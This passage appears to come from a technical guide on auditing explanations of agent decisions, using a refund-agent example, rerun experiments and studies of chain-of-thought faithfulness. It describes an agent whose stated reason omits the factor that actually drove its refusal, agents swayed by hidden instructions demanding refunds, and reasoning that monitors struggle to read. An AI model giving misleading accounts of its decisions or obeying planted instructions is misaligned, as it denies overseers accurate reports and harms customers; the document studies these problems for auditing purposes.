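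*Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) describes a method that tries to explain why a hospital employee opened a patient's file by finding a chain of database entries that connects the patient to the employee. With templates mined from the data and some missing information added, the method could explain over 94 percent of accesses in a large log from the Michigan Health System. Such a chain shows that the employee had a legitimate reason available, but an employee who was treating a neighbour and opened the file out of curiosity would presumably get the same explanation. The method is therefore more reliable at finding a justification for opening the file than at finding the employee's actual motive.

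People and language models can also read a log and write an explanation in ordinary language. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) warns that people tend to explain an opaque agent's behavior by what a person would have done in its place, which may be inaccurate and risks deceiving them. A language model trained on human writing could plausibly make the same mistake.

One safeguard is to keep the agent's own statements apart from other evidence. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) does this for each requirement of a task. It infers from the agent's next action whether the agent treated the requirement as settled, then checks that separately against the agent's own output, such as its reflections, and against what the environment returned, such as tool results.

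In the refund case, one requirement is to establish whether the item is faulty. By refusing, the agent treated this as settled. The support for that is internal if the log contains only the agent's remark that the photo shows no fault, and external if it contains a result from an image-checking tool. If the log contains neither, a reader can say that the agent refused with no recorded check, and doesn't need to guess at its reasons.

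### Collecting reasons from people

When a person makes the decision, the record must include that person's reason and link it to the right action. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected such reasons from people playing Frogger, an arcade game in which the player moves a frog through traffic and then across floating logs. The game paused for 10 seconds after every move while the player explained the move aloud into a microphone. Software transcribed the speech, and the player could correct the text straight away. After the game, players stepped through replays of their moves and could edit the reasons again. Sixty players produced over 2,000 pairs of moves and reasons, in sessions that averaged about 36 minutes.

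The pause makes it possible to match speech to actions, but other parts of the procedure affect what the reasons can show. In early trials players often repeated a move for the same reason, so Ehsan and colleagues added a "redo" button that reused the previous explanation. As a result, one spoken reason can be recorded for several moves. Players who edit a reason during the replay already know whether the frog survived, so the edited text may contain hindsight. Anyone studying the decision should also keep the original transcript.

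Earlier work on the same game used some reasons that no player gave. *Rationalization* (2017) recorded 12 people playing and talking, then used a grammar to generate artificial reasons from the state of the game and the move. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports that the 12 players supplied 225 pairs and calls the collection "semi-synthetic". Unless each reason is labeled with its source, later users of the data can't separate the players' reasons from the grammar's.

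Ehsan and colleagues used their 2,000 pairs to train a neural network to write reasons for new moves. They state that these reasons need not reveal the agent's true decision process. One version of the network received the whole board, and the other received only the area around the frog, which was also enough for a software agent to learn to play well. When 65 people compared the two, 48 said that the whole-board reasons gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the narrower ones. The moves in this study came from human players, who could see the whole board. If the whole-board version were used to explain an agent that received only the area around the frog, it could cite a truck that was never in the agent's input.

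### When asking changes the decision

The Frogger researchers call their procedure "think-aloud", but psychologists use that term for something less demanding. In *How to Study Thinking*, Ericsson and Simon distinguish between people who voice their thoughts as they occur and people who must describe or explain them. Explaining requires people to produce information that the task alone might never have required, which can make their thinking more coherent. Pausing a game to ask for the reason behind each move requires the player to explain.

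Ericsson and Simon compared how well people performed when they spoke while working and when they worked in silence. Several studies found that asking people for explanations changed their performance. Only a handful of experiments supported the claim that plain thinking aloud doesn't change performance. But in at least one study, *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes* (Fox and Charness, 2010), thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns.

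Requiring an explanation can change the decision being recorded, even if the change is an improvement. An employee who has to justify every refusal may reread the policy, notice the exemption for faulty goods and approve the refund. That is good for the customer, but the shop's records would then describe how employees decide when they have to explain themselves, which may differ from how they decide when they don't. A language model's choice can also change if the prompt asks it to write reasons first, since the reasons become part of its input.

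The shop can measure the effect by asking on only some cases, chosen at random. Random choice matters because a manager who asks mainly about difficult cases would see more refusals among them whether or not the question had any effect. The shop then compares the refusal rates of the two groups. If the rates are p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ cases, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

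and the 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference. Suppose the agent refuses 34 percent of 1,000 cases with the question and 30 percent of 1,000 without it. The difference is 4 percentage points, and the interval runs from about −0.1 to 8.1, so the question may have had no effect. With the same rates and 2,000 cases in each group, the interval would run from about 1.1 to 6.9, and the shop could be fairly confident that asking led to more refusals.

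When comparing the groups, the shop should keep every case in the group it was assigned to, even if the agent gave no reason, because the cases without a reason may be unusual. It should also look beyond the average, because if asking turned 50 approvals into refusals and 50 refusals into approvals, the approval rate would stay the same. For a software agent, the shop can detect such changes by rerunning each stored observation several times with the question and several times without it. It can't do this for employees, but it can compare how long decisions take in each group and how many it later reverses on appeal.

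Asking for the explanation after the decision avoids changing the decision, but employees who expect to be asked again may start to prepare. If so, the shop could randomise by shift or by employee instead of by case. A third group that learns of the question only after deciding would help separate the effect of having to explain from the effect of knowing that someone is watching.

Explanations can also influence later decisions if anyone reads them. In Magistrali and Shani's experiment, 12 agents met in pairs over many rounds, and each kept a memory of its last five encounters. One test compared groups whose memories included their partners' real explanations with groups that got no explanations and groups that got random words of the same length. Even with no hostile agents present, the groups with real explanations dismissed alerts more often than either of the others. The comparison with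 random words shows that the difference didn't come simply from having more text in the memory. There were only six sets of runs, all with one small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over elsewhere. But a refund agent that can read its old explanations might be influenced in the same way.

### Choosing the form

The shop could record each reason as a code, such as "outside window", followed by a sentence in the agent's or employee's own words. Codes are easy to count, but a menu without "three earlier refunds" on it leaves no way to record that the history mattered. Free text can capture reasons that nobody anticipated, though someone has to interpret it before counting it. The shop should also avoid tight length limits. Magistrali and Shani allowed "at most one short sentence", which was reasonable for their purpose, but a refund agent would struggle to mention the window, the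 exemption and the photo within that limit.

The shop doesn't have to settle the wording of program-derived accounts in advance. In *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2023) propose producing three accounts from one log. Developers get the detailed events, designers get the beliefs, desires and intentions, and users get an account in the terms of their own field. In the prototype, the platform captures events automatically, so a programmer can't forget to log one. The designers' version uses sentences such as "I committed to desire" followed by the name of the goal. These read like a self-report, but software produces them by filling in a template.

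The next choice is how often to record a reason. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, note that full logs are verbose and can slow a program down. They store only key events, mainly changes in an agent's beliefs, goals and plans, from which a tool can rebuild the agent's state at any point. This suits programs with explicit beliefs. For language models and people, a sensible rule is to require a reason for every consequential action, such as refusing or paying a refund, and for a random sample of routine steps. The shop should set the rule beforehand, because if it requests reasons only after complaints, it will have explanations of its failures and no others to compare them with.

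Some language model providers return a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. A summary may serve a customer better, since raw reasoning can be long and hard to follow, but it is a weaker source for scoring because the summariser may have left out the one line about earlier refunds. The shop should store both if it can obtain them. If it can obtain only the summary, it should label it as one, since nobody can then tell whether the model or the summariser left something out.

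### Missing, replaced and contradictory explanations

Magistrali and Shani also counted how often their agents' explanations failed. Their software drew each action at random, using the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, instead of taking the answer the model wrote. If the model gave dismissal a 60 percent chance and wrote a reason for dismissing, the software would still escalate the alert 40 percent of the time, and the reason wouldn't match the action. The researchers discarded such reasons. Where other agents would see the explanation, the software prompted the model for a new one that fitted the action.

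| Honest agents' decisions | Explanations visible to other agents | Explanations hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 92,874 | 51,482 |
| Action differed from the one argued for | 27.2% | 3.3% |
| Explanation regenerated to fit the action | 11.0% | 0% |
| Explanation left empty | 16.2% | 3.3% |

These rates result from drawing the action separately, as Magistrali and Shani point out, so they don't show how often language models contradict themselves in general. But other systems can also separate the reason from the action. If the refund model gave a reason for approving a refund and the shop's software then blocked the refund, the record would contain a refusal with a reason for approving.

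A record that doesn't track such failures can inflate the score, as the figures for visible explanations show. Suppose an analyst receives only the final texts and checks whether each one supports the action beside it. Empty entries drop out, which leaves 83.8 percent of decisions. Nearly all of these should pass, because the software either kept a matching reason or requested one. The analyst would report agreement close to 100 percent, although the original reason matched the action in only 72.8 percent of decisions. About 13 percent of the remaining texts (11.0 divided by 83.8) would be justifications written after the fact.

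Magistrali and Shani note that mismatches are especially likely when the model's probabilities are near 50 percent. Leaving out entries with missing explanations therefore removes a disproportionate number of close decisions, which are often the ones an auditor most wants to understand.

Every explanation therefore needs a *provenance label*. Besides the author, time and edits covered in "Designing the record", the label should show whether the explanation preceded the action, what information the writer had, and whether anyone requested, reused, summarised or regenerated it. If software replaces an explanation, the record should keep the original, because any contradiction between the two may be more informative than the replacement.

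A missing explanation also needs a label, because "not requested", "requested but empty", "discarded because it contradicted the action" and "lost by the logger" have different causes and remedies. Any score should come with the number of decisions that required an explanation, how many have an original one, and how many fall under each label. Empty replies count as failures, but cases that the shop deliberately left out of its random sample don't.

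The refund record includes an explanation but not yet its source. If the shop can't find out the source, it should enter "unknown", and anyone scoring the record should assume only that someone or something produced the explanation as a justification at some point.

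## Rerunning decisions to find what drove them

Nobody knows where the refund agent's explanation came from, but the shop can still use reruns to find out what the refusal depended on.

### Why a log shows only association

Suppose the shop's log shows that the agent refuses customers with earlier refunds twice as often as other customers. The agent may be refusing them because of the earlier refunds, or because they send more late requests. Both explanations fit the log. If the shop reruns decisions with the earlier refunds deleted and everything else unchanged, lateness can't account for a change in the refusal rate.

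Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, met this problem in a public collection of 24,000 agent runs, some of which contained planted attacks. The data were not enough to tell whether attacks were more dangerous when they arrived through replies from online services or through local files. Service replies carried the attack in 84.9 percent of the runs where it succeeded, but also in 84.6 percent of the tasks that the researchers could classify. After they adjusted for the kind of attack and behaviour, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for services as for local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02.

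Reading a single run closely has similar limits. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to pay a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, pays, and writes a confirmation. The payment is the visible mistake, but the agent committed to it one step earlier. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that always blaming the last step is right 67 to 96 percent of the time on existing tests of failure diagnosis. On failures whose decisive step a rerun can confirm, always blaming the last step does little better than chance.

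### Choosing which decisions to rerun

A simple random sample of the shop's decisions would contain mostly small, routine approvals. To get enough refusals on expensive orders to study, the shop would do better to group decisions by action and stakes, then sample at random from each group. The sample would then have a different mix from the shop's actual decisions, so the shop has to weight each group by its real share when calculating any overall figure.

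Suppose the agent made 7,000 approvals and 3,000 refusals last month, and the shop reruns 100 of each. It finds that earlier refunds drove 20 of the refusals and 2 of the approvals. Refusals were 30 percent of the month's decisions, so the correct estimate for the month is 0.3 × 20 percent + 0.7 × 2 percent, or 7.4 percent. Pooling the sample would give 22 out of 200, or 11 percent, which is too high because refusals make up half the sample.

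Decisions from one episode also tend to resemble each other, because they share a customer, a photo and any mistakes the agent has already made. If each episode supplies *m* decisions and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the effective sample size is the number of decisions divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 200 decisions from 50 episodes of four, and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2.5, so the shop has the equivalent of 80 independent decisions. One remedy is to compute confidence intervals by resampling whole episodes instead of single decisions, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp did with whole tasks.

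Extra reruns don't make up for a small sample of decisions. Rerunning one refusal 1,000 times would reveal a lot about that refusal but nothing about the others.

### The procedure

For each decision in the sample, the shop takes these steps:

1. It restores the stored observation, with the same model, prompt, policy and tools, and checks that the restoration worked.
2. It reruns the decision unchanged, several times, and records each action.
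3. It edits one factor and leaves everything else alone.
4. It reruns the edited version the same number of times, alternating with the unchanged version so that any drift in the model affects both.
5. It subtracts one action rate from the other. The difference is the estimated effect of that edit on that decision.

The second step is needed even though the record already contains the original action. The agent may not choose the same way every time, so a single edited run that ends in approval proves very little.

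Canale and Soulis built this comparison into a benchmark. In their simulated retailer, agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock corrections. When an agent fails a task, a second model reads the run and proposes one replacement action. Their software restores the state just before that step, confirms that every recorded observation comes back byte for byte, inserts the replacement, and lets the original agent finish the task five times. It also reruns the task five times with the agent's original action and subtracts that success rate, so that the second model doesn't get credit for recoveries the agent would have made by luck. The highest-scoring of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. When the researchers made a strong model intervene at the last step, it lost 17.1 points.

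They kept a failed run only if the agent succeeded in at most 20 percent of the unchanged reruns, and a successful run only if it succeeded in at least 80 percent. Of 143 candidate runs, 103 passed. This filter makes sense for a benchmark that needs stable test items, but a shop should keep its closest decisions and rerun them more often, because those are the ones where a small and perhaps improper factor could most easily change the result.

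The edit should be as narrow as possible. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of ten documents that a search agent retrieved at one step, reuses the logged steps before it, and lets the agent continue. It attributes everything the agent then does differently to the missing document, which is too strong a conclusion from a single run because the agent's random choices could also differ. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) avoids this problem by replaying the edited prompt with the same random numbers that the model used the first time. This requires control over how the model samples its words, so a company that rents its model has to rely on repeated runs. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that changing one declared factor from a frozen state doesn't by itself prove a cause, and asks researchers to declare their repeats, controls and possible confounders.

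### What drove the refund decision

The shop reruns the refund decision 20 times unchanged and 20 times with each of four edits. Each effect below is the refusal rate without the edit minus the rate with it. The intervals use the formula for comparing two rates from "Obtaining the explanation".

| Version of the observation | Refusals in 20 reruns | Refusal rate | Effect of the edit | Rough 95% interval |
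|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Bought 10 days ago | 12 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| No earlier refunds | 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.92 |
| Price 20 euros | 18 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.19 to 0.19 |
| Photo removed | 18 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.19 to 0.19 |

The earlier refunds influenced the decision most, but the explanation omits them. It cites the purchase date, which seems to have had a weaker effect, since the agent refused more than half the time even when the item was only 10 days old. The policy has no rule about earlier refunds, so they don't justify the refusal. The fault in the photo would have justified a refund, but removing the photo made no measurable difference.

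The evidence about the date is a little weaker than it looks, because the shop made four comparisons and each one increased the probability of finding an apparent effect by chance. If the shop widens the intervals to account for this, the interval for the date runs from about −0.02 to 0.62, which includes zero. If the shop reran each version 100 times and got the same rates, the widened interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.44. The interval for earlier refunds stays far from zero either way.

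The two zeros don't rule out an effect either, because 20 reruns could have missed one of nearly 0.2 in either direction. The price edit compared 80 euros with 20, both well below the policy's 200-euro threshold, so a higher price might still have mattered. The photo is evidence against refusing, so removing it should make refusals more common. But the agent already refused 18 times out of 20, which left room for only two more. A better test would remove the photo from the version without earlier refunds, where the agent refused only 4 times and the rate has room to rise.

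### Editing the reasoning text

The shop can also edit any reasoning the agent wrote before it refused. It can cut the text off partway, remove it, or replace it with reasoning that favours a different action. If the agent still refuses every time, it probably didn't need the reasoning to reach its decision.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early set of such tests on eight kinds of multiple-choice questions. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. On algebra problems, the model's answer with its full reasoning differed from its answer with no reasoning more than 60 percent of the time. On three sets of mostly elementary science questions, the two answers differed less than 10 percent of the time. Inserting a mistake into one sentence and letting the model continue from there gave a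 similar ranking of the tasks.

They also tested whether the model used the reasoning only as extra time to compute, but replacing the text with dots did not improve accuracy. Another test checked whether its wording carried hidden information, but answers based on a paraphrase were about as accurate. Larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. The percentages come from a 2023 model and shouldn't be applied to current ones, but researchers still use the tests.

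Lanham and colleagues caution that a model that fails the test, having settled on its answer before writing any reasoning, might still describe accurately how it reached that answer. Answers can also depend on the written reasoning even when it barely improves accuracy. On one set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only about 1 point, but the answers depended on the reasoning more strongly than in any other set except algebra.

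A more recent experiment shows how much the result depends on the edit. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose the better of two next actions. They tested it on 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The model chose with its own reasoning, with no reasoning, or after a plausible but wrong rationale that the researchers inserted as if the model had written it.

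| Condition | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice with its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct choice with no reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct choice after a wrong rationale | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Chose the action that the wrong rationale favoured | 81.75% | 28.25% |

Removing the rationale lowered the trained model's accuracy by 5.75 points, a net loss of 23 correct choices out of 400. Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model's reasoning is relevant to its choices, although it evidently makes most of them correctly without any. Removing the original model's reasoning changed its accuracy by just over 1 point, even though the model followed a wrong rationale more than 80 percent of the time. Its accuracy probably changed so little because it was no better than a coin toss to begin with. Removing the reasoning may still have changed many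 individual choices in both directions. Anyone running this test should therefore count how often the action changes, as well as how often it is correct.

The size of the edit matters too. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to move files, and a log marked some of the files as locked. The researchers made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one file started out locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. With their original reasoning, the agents never moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, one model moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and another in 41 of 104. But when the researchers edited only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked, the move changed in only one pair. The agents seem to have followed the plan and conclusions in the rest of the text. In the refund case, deleting the words "three earlier refunds" might likewise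 have no effect if a later sentence still described the customer as suspicious.

Such experiments can also leave out the cases an auditor cares about. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts reasoning steps at different positions and also measures the model's internal states. Following common practice, it uses only samples in which the final answer was correct, which separates failures of reasoning from failures at the task. An audit that did the same would exclude the refund decision, because the refusal was wrong.

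All these tests need informative reasoning text, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that monitors were less able to detect misbehaviour from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text than from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Mechanistic and behavioural faithfulness

Comparing an explanation with the observation and the action takes much less work than rerunning anything. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) explain what such a comparison can establish in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a study of driving models that take in camera images, write a few steps of reasoning and produce a path for the car. *Mechanistic faithfulness* requires the scene to influence the path only through the written steps. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even though the image has not changed. *Behavioural faithfulness* requires only that the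 recorded parts fit together: the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the chosen manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful model would pass every one of these checks, given a perfect judge of consistency. But a model can also pass without being faithful, because it can compute its path directly from the image and write a matching explanation alongside it. In the refund record, the item was 34 days old and the policy has a 30-day window, so a refusal fits both. A consistency check on those parts would find nothing wrong, although the reruns show that the earlier refunds mattered more.

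Mechanistic faithfulness is impractical to train for directly, so Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model for consistency. They built a critic that checked each link in the model's reasoning, and they rewarded the model when the links passed. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4 percent of the model's outputs were consistent throughout. A model rewarded only for staying close to an expert's path reached 43.4 percent, and one also rewarded for matching expert reasoning reached 57.5 percent. The consistency-trained model's path was about 4 percent further from the expert's than that of the model trained on paths alone.

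These gains depend partly on the judge. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, supplied the labels that trained the critic and also produced the final scores, so the driving model may have learned some of Gemini's tendencies. However, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 percent of the links they compared.

The researchers also ran something closer to a causal test. They used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes, and checked whether the reasoning and the path both responded appropriately. Both did in 7.6 percent of cases for their model and 4.6 percent for the best competitor. The 1.6-fold improvement they report is a difference of about five scenes to three, which could easily be chance. Training for consistency clearly made the text more consistent, but it remains an open question whether the text came to control the driving.

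Mechanistic faithfulness isn't always desirable, either. It requires a model to follow its reasoning even when someone has tampered with it. In the ALFWorld experiment, the original model followed tampered reasoning far more often than the trained one, and chose worse actions as a result. An operator may prefer an agent that checks its reasoning against the facts before acting, even if the reasoning text then explains its decisions less completely.

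### Edits that create unrealistic cases

Testing explanations by editing the input is older than language model agents. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which move to make in each situation. The program usually observes a list of numbers, or *features*, such as positions and speeds, and an explanation ranks them by their importance to the move. One test replaces the top-ranked features with zeros, which should change the move if the ranking is right. A second does the same to the bottom-ranked features, which should leave the move unchanged. Two more tests add a little random noise to features instead of replacing them with zeros.

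In the game Lunar Lander, researchers masked the features that the best explanation method had ranked as important, and the agent's moves before and after masking agreed at a level of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they masked the features it had ranked as unimportant, agreement was 0.69. In Flappy Bird, though, six of the seven methods showed the reverse of this expected pattern, and moves stayed the same more often when the researchers masked "important" features. That agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, so it may well keep doing nothing whatever the researchers mask, much as the refund agent had little room to refuse more often.

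The choice of edit also changed the ranking of the methods. Xiong and colleagues' own method won most of the comparisons that used zeros but did only moderately well with noise. They blame the noise tests, arguing that perturbation lacks a solid theory and often gives imprecise results. That criticism is sensible, but it also applies to zeros. In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, a position of zero means the cart is in the centre, so replacing the position with zero makes the cart appear centred instead of hiding where it is.

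The refund edits carry the same risk. If the shop changes the purchase date to 10 days ago but the customer's message still says "I bought this last month", the agent may react to the contradiction. If the shop removes the photo but leaves "see attached", the agent may suspect fraud. The shop has to change a fact everywhere it appears, including any database the agent can query, or the agent may look up the history and find the three refunds again.

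To check whether editing itself disturbs the agent, the shop could make a control edit, such as changing the order number, which shouldn't matter, and confirm that the refusal rate stays near 0.90. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend a similar control for an agent's history, using neutral text of the same length. The source of the text can matter as much as its content. They cite an experiment in which moving identical wrong claims between a model's own thoughts and messages from users, tools or memory changed the model's correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. So the shop should edit the refund history in place rather than add a note telling the agent to ignore it.

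### Factors that act together

The two effects in the refund table add up to 1.00, but removing both factors can't lower the refusal rate by more than 0.90, because the agent refused only 90 percent of the time before either was removed. Sampling error may account for the excess, or the factors may interact, for instance if earlier refunds make the agent more likely to refuse mainly when the customer is also late.

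To find out, the shop has to edit both at once. Suppose it then gets 2 refusals in 20, a rate of 0.10. Changing the date lowers the rate by 0.30 when the earlier refunds are present, but only by 0.10 (from 0.20 to 0.10) when they are absent, for an average of 0.20. Removing the earlier refunds lowers the rate by 0.70 with the original date and by 0.50 with the changed date, for an average of 0.60. The two averages now add up to 0.80, the total drop from 0.90 to 0.10.

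These averages are *Shapley values*, which divide credit by averaging each factor's effect over every possible order of removing the factors. Shah tested the method on a simulated failure that occurred only if two steps both went wrong. The method assigned 0.44 to one step and 0.45 to the other, close to an even split of the true total of 0.91. Treating each step separately gave a total that was too high. Shah checked the method only on artificial cases with known answers, so its accuracy on real agents is unproven.

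Removing one factor at a time can also miss real drivers, and this error is harder to notice. If lateness and earlier refunds were each enough to cause a refusal, removing either one alone would change nothing, and the table would show zero for both. Testing every combination would catch this, but four factors make 16 combinations, or 320 reruns at 20 each. Removing only pairs of factors that could plausibly each cause the refusal alone would take fewer reruns.

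### Decisions that can't be restored

A saved state can be incomplete even when every copy restored from it behaves the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5 percent of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20 percent did. The saved state left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

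Restored copies can all share the same omission, so they need checking against the original run, not just against each other. Checking only the final result would have missed every divergence in the experiment, because the scripted program that stood in for the agent retried until it succeeded. The experiment used no language model, so it can't show how much such omissions would affect a real agent's choices.

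Decisions are also harder to rerun on hosted models. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, it reproduced none of four replies. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34. Four replies are too few to generalise from, and comparing refusal rates doesn't require identical replies as long as the chances of each action stay the same. However, a new model version can change those chances without notice. If the provider has withdrawn the original model, a similar refusal rate from its successor wouldn't show that both models refuse for the same reasons.

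Live systems may be impossible to rewind. A rerun of the refund agent could send a real email or pay out real money, and Shah's method leaves out tools with such side effects. The shop can substitute recorded tool results, but only until the agent requests something it didn't request the first time. This can happen quickly, and in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's trial with the hosted model, 52 of 56 regenerated calls had already diverged from the original run. The shop can avoid this problem by comparing only the agent's next action after the edit.

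Another way is to simulate what would have followed. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) do this for self-driving cars in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*. In their example, a car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in and slows down. Their program goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates many ways the traffic could have developed. It then looks for the features that most often accompany a lane change, such as the other vehicle's slowness. This needs no access to the real road, but because many things vary at once, the program ranks causes by their correlation with the lane change in simulated traffic. In the researchers' tests, the ranking was robust to errors in the simulator, but the method cannot identify a cause that the simulator leaves out entirely.

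### Actions too rare to estimate

Some of the most important actions almost never happen. The shop may want to know what would lead its agent to pay out an order above 200 euros without passing it to a person. If this happens in none of 20 reruns, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 reruns with no cases. The shop would need roughly 23,500 reruns of each version to reliably detect that an edit doubles the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

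If the software reports the probability of each action in the decision record, the shop can compare 0.1 percent with 0.2 percent directly, without waiting for the action to occur. When the agent reasons first, the probability depends on what it happened to write, so the shop has to average over several samples of reasoning. The shop can also start its reruns later in the episode, when the action has become more likely, but edits made there will miss anything that influenced the agent earlier.

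## Scoring completeness

The reruns showed that the purchase date and the earlier refunds drove the refusal. The explanation mentions only the date, so it is half complete when scored against those two drivers. But the shop's policy also covers the condition of the goods, which the explanation omits, and a customer considering an appeal needs information in neither the policy nor the drivers. The shop should therefore declare its reference list before anyone reads the explanations, because an analyst who reads them first can pick a list that the explanations already satisfy.

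### Three reference lists

A *policy list* contains the matters that the rules require a decision to address. For the refund, these are the 30-day window, the condition of the goods and the price limit. This list suits appeals and audits, where someone has to show that a decision was justified. The shop must decide whether to list rules that turn out not to apply. A customer whose item cost 80 euros doesn't need to read about the 200-euro limit, but an auditor may want to see that the agent checked it, so the limit stays on the list here.

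A *driver list* contains the factors that changed the action in reruns. It is the right list for a developer looking for a fault, or for anyone who suspects the agent relies on something it shouldn't. It also needs a cutoff. After the shop corrects for making four comparisons, the interval for the purchase date just includes zero. If the shop lists only drivers whose interval excludes zero, the date is left out, and the explanation's score falls from one out of two to zero out of one.

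A *reader list* contains what a particular reader needs for a particular task. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions or an agent's behaviour as a whole. The refund customer asks about a single action, while a manager who wants to know how the agent generally treats faulty goods asks about its behaviour as a whole. No explanation of one refusal could be complete for the manager.

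One way to draft a reader list is to study what people include when they explain an agent's behaviour themselves. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II, predicted the next action and explained it in their own words. Their 240 explanations mostly referred to a later action that the current one made possible, such as training soldiers now in order to attack. The equivalent for the refund customer is what can happen next: whether an appeal is possible, and what evidence would help. The refund explanation includes neither. What people choose to say isn't proof of what they need, though, so the shop should also check whether readers do the task worse when an item is missing. (Readers' own ratings of completeness measure something else, which "Checking explanations against outcomes and readers'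 decisions" covers.)

### Scoring the refund explanation

The plain score counts every listed item equally:

completeness = (listed items mentioned) / (all listed items)

The effect-weighted score applies only to drivers. It counts each driver by the size of its effect in the reruns, ignoring the sign:

weighted completeness = (sum of the effects of the drivers mentioned) / (sum of the effects of all listed drivers)

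| Reference list | Items | Mentioned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy matters | Window, condition of the goods, price limit | Window | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Drivers | Purchase date, earlier refunds | Purchase date | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Drivers, weighted by effect | Purchase date (0.30), earlier refunds (0.70) | Purchase date | 0.30/1.00 = 0.30 |

A developer who used only the driver list would never notice that the explanation left out the fault, because removing the photo made no measurable difference to the agent. The policy has no rule about earlier refunds, so they appear only on the driver list. The agent could have written "The request was late, the item is not faulty and the price is under the limit" and scored 1.00 on the policy list while leaving out the main driver. That explanation would also be wrong about the fault, but completeness measures only whether an explanation addresses a matter,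 not whether it does so correctly.

Weighting is useful because omitting the strongest driver then lowers the score more than omitting a trivial one. But weighting by separate effects gives misleading scores when drivers interact. If either the date or the earlier refunds had been enough to cause a refusal alone, both separate effects would have been zero, and the formula would have divided zero by zero. The averaged effects from the previous section account for interactions. They are 0.20 for the date and 0.60 for the earlier refunds, which gives a score of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25.

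Reporting the weighted score to two decimals also overstates its precision. The interval for the date's effect runs from 0.05 to 0.55, so even if the effect of the earlier refunds were exactly 0.70, the score could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.44.

### Matching reasons to the list

Someone has to split each explanation into its stated reasons before counting anything. "You are outside the window and have already had several refunds" gives two reasons, while "You are late, as the 30 days have passed" gives one reason twice. The StarCraft researchers divided each explanation by hand into small pieces and gave each piece a code, such as "goal", "feature" or "uncertainty". To score completeness, the shop needs one code for each item on its list and another for reasons that match no item.

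The coders also need a rule for what counts as a match, and the rule depends on the list. On the policy list, "The photo shows a fault, but the customer caused it" counts as a match for the condition of the goods, even though it dismisses the fault. On the driver list, "You have had three earlier refunds, but I refused only because of the date" shouldn't count as a match for the earlier refunds, because it denies that they affected the decision.

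The choice of matcher can change the results. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic matchers to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning, in which a model had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint in the question. Each matcher checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgement in 74.4 percent of cases. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases without keywords raised this to 82.6 percent. A single model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found acknowledgement in 69.7 percent.

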